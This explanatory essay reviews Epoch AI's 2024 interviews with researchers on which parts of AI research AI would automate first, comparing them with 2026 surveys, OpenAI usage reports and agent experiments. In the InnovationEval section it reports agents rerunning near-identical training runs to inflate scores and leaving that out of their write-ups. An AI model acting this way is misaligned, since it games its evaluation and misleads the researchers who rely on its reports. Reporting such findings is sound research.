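# Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers on automating AI research

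## What did Epoch AI ask, and whom?

On 27 August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published interviews with eight AI researchers about which parts of their own work AI could take over. Epoch's David Owen wrote them up in a full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), and a shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, paid for the work. According to AISI's cross-post of the summary, the interviews aimed to explore why researchers' predictions differ and to collect their ideas for testing the relevant AI abilities. All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to centre on engineering, meaning turning a chosen idea into working code and experiments, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed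 widely about how fast this would happen and how much it would help.

AI research and development (here "AI research") is the work of making AI systems better, from choosing a question to training and testing a model. Unlike most other work that AI might take over, it produces better AI. If AI systems do part of this work, the systems they help build may be able to do more of it, and progress may become self-reinforcing. Alan Turing raised this idea in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" for a runaway version of the process.

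Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break the loop into two steps. Better AI systems add to the effective research workforce, and that workforce then produces still better systems. Earlier technologies had such loops too, since better chips run better chip-design tools. The loop could run much faster with AI software because a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while a better chip must first be manufactured. Several factors slow the loop, including limited compute (the computing power used to train models and run experiments) and any tasks that AI cannot yet do. A single such task may hold back all the others, so a useful forecast has to cover which tasks AI will automate first as well as when.

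### Forecasts before the interviews

The forecasts available in 2024 were mostly about timing. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted replied. Some respondents estimated when machines could do the whole job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than a person. Owen notes that individual forecasts for automating researchers' work ranged from years to centuries. The averages were unstable too. According to AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, the expected date for automating AI researchers had moved 25 years closer since the previous round a year before.

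The survey's forecasts depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every *task*, the combined forecast reached even odds in 2047, compared with 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*, though the two events sound nearly the same. Owen reads the survey as showing that more than half of respondents gave at least even odds to automating all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but that figure comes from the question about every human task, and Owen acknowledges in a footnote that other phrasings gave other results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the question about the AI researcher's job also had the highest skip rate in the survey. About one in ten of those who saw one version of it left it blank.

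The survey answers don't explain why respondents disagreed. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, in a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. Someone who answers 2030 and someone who answers 2150 may disagree about how fast AI is improving, what an AI researcher does all day, or what the question means, and their answers don't show which. Forecasts for different parts of AI research lay more than a decade apart, which suggested that views of what researchers do deserved attention. Respondents gave AI at least even odds of fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model a little further) unaided by 2028, but they put the same odds on AI replicating a good machine-learning paper 12 years out, and on AI researching and writing one 19 years out.

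Owen therefore started from labour economics, where people who study automation look at tasks rather than whole occupations. A new technology usually changes only some of a worker's tasks. Under full automation, AI does a task in place of a person. Under partial automation, it helps a person do the task faster. Economists add a third form, deskilling, in which the technology lowers the skill that a task demands. By 2024, AutoML software could pick a model's settings by itself, which fully automated one narrow step of AI research. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot made programmers somewhat more productive, perhaps the less skilled ones most of all, which is partial automation with some deskilling. The difference between full and partial automation greatly affects speed, because a lab that fully automates programming is limited by its computers rather than by its programmers.

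Economists predict which tasks will be automated by methods such as rating each task by the skills it needs or matching job descriptions to patents. According to Owen, these methods explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. They also can't predict when AI might do half of the researcher-hours that go into a leading language model. Epoch AI interviewed researchers at length, task by task, to get closer to such a prediction.

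### The participants and the interview

Participants had to have published at a leading machine-learning conference or have similar experience. Owen looked in particular for people who had devised better model designs or algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped build large models. He directly invited people he found through recent publications or professional connections, as well as people they referred.

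Three of the eight researchers worked at large industry AI labs or had done so recently. Two worked for open-source efforts, two were graduate students in academic groups, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped develop large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, at leading labs or for leading open-source projects. Three of these worked mainly on training and one on testing finished models. The other four worked on post-training improvements, on new designs and algorithms, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Six of the eight mainly did research themselves, and two mainly managed.

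The report identifies speakers only as P1 to P8 and does not match them to employers. This protects the participants, but nobody can check whether the optimists came from the big labs. It is reasonable to suspect that they did. A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

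Each interview lasted an hour and was semi-structured, which means that the interviewer works from a fixed list of questions but follows up freely. The plan had five parts:

| Part | Planned minutes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 | Context, structure and terminology |
| Current work | 10–20 | A typical day, then the main tasks in more detail |
| Predictions | 10–20 | Which tasks AI could or could not automate in the next five years, why, and with what effects |
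| Sample tasks | 20–40 | How much time an AI that could do each task would save, and how well the test matches real work |
| Testing in general | 5–20 | Other tasks worth testing, and how to detect AI speeding up AI research |

The other four parts add up to at least half an hour, so under this plan the sample tasks took between a third and a half of the conversation. This large share reflects the study's third goal, which was to get researchers' opinions on evaluations, or tests of what an AI system can do.

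### The two sample tasks

Both samples came from evaluations that other groups were then building for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Owen chose them because they resemble real research more closely than the online data-science contests used in many tests. They were also suitably difficult, being too hard for the AI systems of the day but much easier than an unsolved research problem.

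The first task was to replace the attention mechanism in an existing language model with "sparse attention". A language model handles text as a sequence of small pieces, each about a word or part of a word. Attention lets the model use other pieces when interpreting each one, so that it can, for example, link "it" to a noun three sentences back. Ordinary attention compares every piece with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about a million for 1,000 pieces to about four million for 2,000. Sparse attention reduces the computation by making only some of these comparisons, such as those between near neighbours. The agent would receive the model's code and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It would have to rewrite the attention code, train the model a little further so that the weights adjust to the change,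 and measure how well the result performs. The experiment is well defined, and the agent does not have to choose a research direction, because someone else has already decided that sparse attention is worth trying.

The second task was to fix a "CUDA stream concurrency error". CUDA is the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips, which do most of the computing in AI. A stream is a queue of jobs for the chip. Jobs within one queue run in order, but the chip may work on several queues at once, and they can finish in any order unless the programmer makes one wait for another. So a job in one queue can read a set of numbers before a job in another has finished writing them. Because these bugs depend on timing, the same program can run correctly nine times and fail on the tenth, and the programmer may spend longer reproducing the bug than fixing it.

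Most participants thought that an AI able to do such work unaided would save them a good deal of time.

### How much weight the design can bear

Owen used thematic analysis, a common method for studying interviews. The analyst labels passages that make a similar point (called coding), groups the labels into themes, and rereads the answers to see who holds which view. Owen first coded the answers to each question, then included the follow-ups in later passes. The study's counts come from this process. For example, Owen classified four people as "somewhat optimistic" based on what they had said; they did not choose that label themselves.

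Owen does not report that a second person coded the interviews independently, a check that can show how much such placements depend on the reader. Field and colleagues also relied on one person to develop their themes, and list this as a limitation. In the Epoch study, the risk that a placement depends on the reader is greatest between the "pessimistic" and "somewhat optimistic" participants. Both groups expected coding assistants to keep improving. They differed over how much this would help, which a reader has to judge by tone as much as by content.

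The interviews are good at bringing out reasons, which the survey could not do. For example, the two pessimists also doubted that an AI able to do the sample tasks would speed up research much. They therefore disagreed with the others partly about what research needs, not just about how fast AI would improve.

The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a view is. Owen suggests that eight interviews give a sense of "even which opinions are more prevalent", which seems too generous. If one AI researcher in five disagreed with a claim, eight researchers picked at random would still all endorse it about one time in six. Splits such as six to two are even weaker evidence. Small samples are normal in this field. For example, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, drew on 8 experts and 10 practised forecasters for a pilot survey about the effects of automating AI research.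 But such counts shouldn't be read as percentages of the profession.

The eight were not a random sample, either. People who know staff at a forecasting organisation, or whose friends do, may have thought more about automation than their colleagues, and may have picked up similar opinions about it. It is hard to say which way this would push the results. Owen does not report how many people declined or how many came through each route, whereas Field and colleagues report that they invited 182 people to get their 25 participants, and found 10 of those through their networks and referrals. They also asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, an easy precaution that the Epoch report does not mention.

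The predictions cover five years, to about August 2029, so events can prove them wrong. But the five-year horizon hides differences, because "not within five years" could mean six years or never. It may also have made the answers more cautious. Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely something was by a fixed year, and others in what year it would reach a fixed probability. The first group gave systematically later forecasts. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's forecast was 34 years and the second group's was 17. A question about "the next five years" is closer to the one the first group answered.

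Both sample tasks were engineering tasks, so participants never had to estimate what a comparable test of planning or of interpreting results would be worth to them. The study therefore provides limited evidence about the benefits of automating the rest of research. The choice of samples probably did not cause the agreement on engineering, though, because participants made their predictions before seeing the samples. They may still have been primed, since the introduction covered the context of the study and they had just described a typical working day, which for most researchers includes a lot of coding and debugging.

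The estimates of time saved need the most caution. Participants guessed how they spent their hours, then how many of those hours a system that did not yet exist would take over. Owen calls the figures "approximate and speculative" and proposes measuring researchers' time directly, for instance by recording their screens.

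## Which tasks did the researchers expect AI to take over first, and why?

Participants described AI research as a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment and analyses the results, which often suggest the next hypothesis. There are smaller loops inside this one. A strange result may turn out to be a bug, and finding the bug takes its own hypotheses and experiments. Owen split the four stages into eight tasks and judged how easily AI could automate each:

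| Stage | Task | Examples | Ease of automation | Owen's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, thinking of ways to improve a system | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment plan, setting priorities | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
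| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of an experiment, creating a dataset | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making existing code faster, preparing a system for large-scale use | Unclear | Unclear progress so far, and mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing errors, finding their causes, fixing them | Easier | People can check fixes easily, and even simple fixes help |
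| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Allocating compute and investigating network faults when many chips train one model together | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details, and the work differs a lot by role |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, spotting and resolving failures | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
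| Analysing results | Analysing results | Deciding whether results support a hypothesis, working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

Owen rated the eight tasks based on what participants said, without participants scoring the tasks themselves, and some ratings are based on very little evidence. Only two participants distinguished organising training runs from monitoring them. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate job, whereas P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. Owen did not rate communication or studying other people's work, though most participants mentioned both.

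The table only partly supports the claim "engineering first". Owen's easier group contains three of the five engineering tasks and no other kind of task. The other two engineering tasks, performance engineering and organising distributed training, are in neither the easier nor the harder group.

Owen's stage names can be misleading because "designing experiments" includes coding and debugging. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divided Owen's stages between research scientists and research engineers. They assigned designing experiments to the scientists and analysing results to the engineers, nearly the reverse of what Owen's ratings suggest. But they also listed writing code and fixing bugs as typical engineers' work, so they probably interpreted "designing experiments" differently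 rather than disagreeing with the finding.

Eight tasks is also a coarse division. Epoch AI later identified more than sixty in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list named after a US database of jobs and their tasks. Epoch split any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need research taste (skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing), because people disagree about those.

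Owen's table rates debugging "easier," but the category looks worth splitting, because that rating fits crashes much better than bugs that produce wrong results without crashing. Six participants stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty, and three thought that a bug with an explicit error message might be easier for AI than one without. P8 gave the example of code that runs without an error message but produces mathematically wrong results.

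### Planning is quick and engineering is slow

Six participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important. P3 said a researcher who picks an unimportant topic can't rescue the project later. But the participants' descriptions suggest that planning takes little dedicated time. Owen adds that this time is hard to measure because planning overlaps with reading and with designing experiments.

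All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging matter and take a lot of time. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement UL2, a fairly complex method for training language models. P3 guessed that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work. P4 had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the five interviewees, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, similarly said that coding time usually limits small experiments.

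An AI system that can only do engineering could save researchers many hours. Automating high-level planning would save far fewer, but better planning could make the remaining hours much more productive.

Owen's two accounts differ slightly on whether engineering remains a core part of the work for senior researchers. In the full report, Owen writes that it was a core part "in most cases", and that more senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. In the shorter summary, it was a core part "in all cases", even as people became more senior. The full report is probably the better guide, since it describes how the work changed. P6 offered a way to reconcile the two by suggesting that AI researchers who aren't doing engineering are almost always managing people who are.

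### The five obstacles

Participants named five weaknesses that kept AI from automating more of their work:

| Obstacle | Raised by | Of whom expected substantial improvement within five years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a new method failed, and the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | A model scores 75% on a test, and the agent has to work out for itself how to reach 80% |
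| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | An AI system can take in a whole codebase but can't make good use of it |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | A programmer looks for a way to structure code that serves most of deep learning and also suits the chip |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | A researcher invents a training method that works only at very large scale, so small models offer no precedent |

All four participants who raised reliability said it matters because somebody has to check an unreliable system's work. If checking takes long enough, automation saves no time. P2 had already found that AI-generated code contained errors that took time to debug, and that AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would.

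Ease of checking helps explain the ordering. If a fix for a crash fails, the program usually still crashes, so the researcher finds out quickly and with little effort. A wrong interpretation of an experiment may go unnoticed and misdirect the next month's work. An AI system that makes mistakes equally often at both tasks would therefore be much more useful for debugging than for analysing results.

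Owen links creating hypotheses and analysing results to open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty. Unlike a task such as adding sparse attention, choosing a research direction comes with no clear instruction or ready-made method.

These obstacles also affect engineering, which helps explain the "unclear" ratings. The table's example of deep reasoning is about writing CUDA code, and its example of open-ended planning is about improving a model's performance. Long context probably matters more for performance engineering than for prototypes, because performance engineers usually modify a large, mature codebase, while P8 described writing prototypes from scratch and keeping them as simple as possible. AI models also can't learn much of the work of organising distributed training from typical research papers, because, according to P5, it consists of dealing with problems in large computer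 clusters that such papers would never mention.

Half of the researchers who raised reliability or open-ended planning as a problem expected substantial improvement within five years, while none of those who raised deep reasoning or novelty did. This fits the predicted order of automation, but only two researchers raised deep reasoning and only two raised novelty. In each case, the other six may have thought the problem minor, or may simply not have mentioned it.

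### How much would change by 2029?

Participants agreed much more about which tasks were hard than about when AI would be able to do them. Most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions and were describing only the most likely outcome.

Two of the researchers were pessimistic, expecting coding assistants to improve and to help with routine software work but to have only a modest effect on AI research. P1 thought that an assistant working alongside a researcher could raise productivity by 20–50% at most, and called even that optimistic. P1's main reason was that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which seemed far from finding simple truths in messy data. But P1 thought that AI that replaced researchers' labour, rather than assisting it, might speed up research suddenly and substantially.

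Four researchers were somewhat optimistic. They expected better versions of existing tools, such as a stronger Copilot or software that checks code for common mistakes. They thought these tools would help, especially because coding takes up so much of researchers' time, but that AI would fully automate few tasks.

The two extremely optimistic participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. P7 imagined a model that would manage the codebase, run the experiments and perhaps also manage the next large training run. Based on how these two said they spend their time, such agents could automate at least half of their work. People would then focus on planning and analysis.

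In the summary, Owen attributes these differences mostly to timing and writes that essentially all participants thought automating engineering would be enough to speed up AI research substantially. That is hard to reconcile with the views of P8, who doubted that automating implementation would help research much.

### P8's objection

Two participants worried that researchers need to know their code in detail even if an agent could write all of it. P8, who put this most strongly, argued that writing the code yourself the first time you do something makes you see every decision you have to make, and that you need to keep track of those decisions to debug the code later. More capable agents would not by themselves resolve this concern, because it is about what the researcher understands.

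Experiments in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) support P8's premise that people understand code better when they write it. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group did the task faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started with.

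*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller gap in an experiment with 35 participants, including students and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot's help, and the researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone, and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had a significantly worse understanding of the code, so how researchers use AI may matter as much as whether they use it.

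Neither experiment tests P8's conclusion that research would suffer. The programs were small, the instructions were clear, and nobody had to form a new hypothesis from the results. Research groups already divide this work, with senior people planning and interpreting experiments that junior colleagues code. If those senior people do good research, researchers don't always need to write the code themselves. P8 could reply that a junior colleague understands the code and can answer questions about it, and P2 found AI weak at this. The objection would therefore be much weaker if AI systems learned to explain their work as well as a good colleague does.

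### Were these eight people unusual?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 described a similar path in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually does research itself. One researcher at a leading AI company thought that a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research. The Epoch participants expected the same order, but were less confident that progress in coding would lead to the later stages.

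Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the exceptional ideas. If this is right, AI lacks judgement, and "novelty" is a slightly misleading name for the obstacle.

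*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay about the interviews, adds a reason why coding should come first. A computer can automatically check whether code works, which makes it much easier to train and test AI on programming problems. No such check exists for which scientific hypotheses will prove promising. Field also reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. These researchers sound much more optimistic than those in the Epoch interviews, but AI had improved for another year by then, and they were not limited to a five-year horizon.

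Toner and colleagues reached a similar ordering after a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They ranked the work by how hard it seemed to automate, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. They put performance optimisation and managing computer clusters on the lowest level with the rest of engineering, so they separated engineering from other work more clearly than Owen did.

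None of these groups is a random sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues reached ten participants through contacts and referrals. They found seven more by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including ones on self-improving models and AI for coding. Many of these people already had a professional interest in automating research.

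The interviewers also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI moves from directed research tasks to fully autonomous research, and described it to those who didn't know it. They had already asked what participants expected, so the scenario probably did not cause the agreement among them, but it may have made their answers more alike. The agreement is good evidence of what people who think about automating AI research expect, but weaker evidence of what AI researchers as a whole expect.

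## Has AI taken over engineering before research direction?

Five of the eight participants wanted to answer this question by measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, rather than by testing agents working alone. The two pessimists pressed for this most strongly, while the two extremely optimistic participants wanted to test agents. Three participants worried that agents' test scores might be a poor guide to real automation, because in 2024 researchers mostly used AI as an assistant.

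Two participants wanted tests of harder, open-ended work, which might hold research back even after AI had mastered the easier tasks. P6 suggested giving an agent a system with no faults and asking it to improve performance by changing whatever it chose. P7 suggested using small experiments to predict how a method would behave at a much larger scale. Four people asked for many variations on each task, in case one resembled an example in a model's training data. P5 proposed splitting a task like sparse attention into perhaps 15 graded steps to show partial progress.

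Both kinds of evidence now exist, though productivity is hard to measure. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but this adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The survey also relied on people's own estimates, a problem that records of what researchers do with agents avoid.

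### Records from inside OpenAI

The most detailed records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't require the system to set research direction, since people still have to define the tasks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal.

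By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people did. But these figures measure how long agents ran, not what they achieved. If a researcher sets four agents on the same problem and keeps one answer, the figures include all four agents' time.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers seem to be taking many debugging problems to agents instead of to each other.

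More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still involved at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimating how often agents succeed without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

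Success also varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI estimated it at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article about the report, described the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh if the estimate counts only unaided successes, because agents may have finished some of the other tasks with help. The gap fits Owen's ratings quite well, since Owen put monitoring in the easier group and was unsure about performance engineering, the category closest to serving code.

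### How much of the agents' work is planning?

For its September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using a task list that Epoch AI had published in June. The list has six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating. Each category contains narrower groups of tasks. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, looking after hardware and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, though it calls these ratings "quite subjective". The list was meant partly to let labs describe their use of AI in the same terms.

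Agents produced more text in every category in August than in January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring grew notably after that, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

Planning's small share of agents' output is weaker support for "engineering first" than it seems, because planning takes few words and little time for people too. A decision to drop a project may fit in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. If agents made every strategic decision at OpenAI, they would probably still write far more code than plans, so the small share doesn't show whether AI is bad at planning. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence of who makes the decisions. But people may keep those decisions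 because they want control, rather than because AI would make them badly.

Outside the labs, AI already has some influence on research direction. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. These scientists worked in seven fields, from biology to physics, and had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so researchers at AI labs may behave differently.

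### Giving agents a whole project

OpenAI's agents worked on tasks that people had chosen and often steered. To find out what agents do without that help, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data.

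For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and further credits for graphics chips to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, including a missing system directory that kept crashing rented machines. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 team collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

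Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested them. They used small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A second AI agent, acting as referee, never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

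Two projects are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. But bias seems unlikely to explain such low scores, particularly since the AI referee had found many of the same faults. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. It is unclear how much these projects resemble the work that drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of that work may consist of improving well-defined scores, and agents have beaten human experts at some such tasks.

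Owen returned to the subject in October 2026 with a test that did have a well-defined score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported early results from InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to invent a better method for post-training (the training that follows a language model's initial training). They compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to running one graphics chip for 125 days.

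Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the starting method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score, and they recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. In 2024, participants worried that an agent might report a failure nobody could interpret. A false success is arguably worse, because a researcher has less reason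 to check it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents tended to give up attractive claims in favour of negative results. The task may explain the difference, because luck can raise a single number but is less help in persuading an expert that a paper is good.

### Is execution solved?

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about SDPO in training. These runs therefore tested whether AI could make a known idea work, rather than whether it could invent one. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several poor results. Neither matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. They conclude that implementing ideas is still a bottleneck, whereas Kirgis and colleagues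 conclude that agents can do the engineering of AI research.

I think most of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "execution".

Kirgis and colleagues counted the engineering as done if the experiments ran and produced results, while Owen and Bye asked whether a method worked as well as it had for its inventors. Code can run without errors and still perform badly because of a subtle mistake or poorly chosen settings, and P8 had called such silent faults the hard part of debugging. Agents in 2026 could get experiments of this size running by themselves, but they could not reliably get a difficult method to perform well.

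### Can AI tell which ideas are worth pursuing?

Whole-project tests are expensive, and a failure may have several causes. Two papers from November 2026 tried to isolate research taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The team then compared the proposals with papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

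The human benchmark was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The agents' proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They matched human papers far more often on the problem and motivation than on the concrete approach and research plan. Generating more proposals did not close the gap. This fits the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents started with sensible hypotheses and then tested them badly.

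Zhong and colleagues judged research taste against what a research community published, which partly reflects fashion, funding and available data. A brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would therefore score poorly. To check for this, they asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews, so probably few of them were excellent ideas that people had overlooked, although experts from a field may share its blind spots. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the agents, because people writing in 2026 could read each other's new work. The models included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might do better.

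Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used a simpler test. They showed eight models a project's goal and results, with two possible next steps, one recommended in the project's own paper and the other taken from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time. Individual models chose the recommended step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

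Authors' recommendations are also an unreliable standard. A paper's "future work" section may list what the authors had no time for rather than their best idea. In a pilot with ten people, 61.1% of choices agreed with the authors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The human and model figures are not directly comparable because each person saw a pair in only one order. If people often disagree with the authors, a model that does so doesn't necessarily have bad taste. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct.

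### What mathematics adds

None of the participants who named deep reasoning or novelty as an obstacle expected substantial improvement within five years. In mathematics, substantial improvement took about two years. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a computer had checked every step.

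AI can evidently reason deeply and find new ideas when a computer can check the answer, so the lack of a good check explains its weakness at research better than a general inability to reason does. A score alone is not a good check. InnovationEval had a score, but each attempt took hours of computing and the results varied by chance, whereas a proof checker determines exactly whether a proof is valid. The mathematical results also don't test whether AI can choose a research direction, because people had decided long before that these problems were worth solving.

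### Scoring the 2024 predictions

On order, the participants were broadly right. The evidence from 2026 lines up with most of Owen's ratings:

| Task | Rating in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | People still set priorities; AI often finds sensible problems |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Weak: poor tests of reasonable hypotheses, few matches with human approaches |
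| Prototype engineering | Easier | Agents did it unaided in both case studies |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | 25% success at writing inference and serving code |
| Debugging | Easier | Agents fixed most technical faults; silent faults remain a concern |
| Organising distributed training | Unclear | Little direct evidence |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | 79% success |
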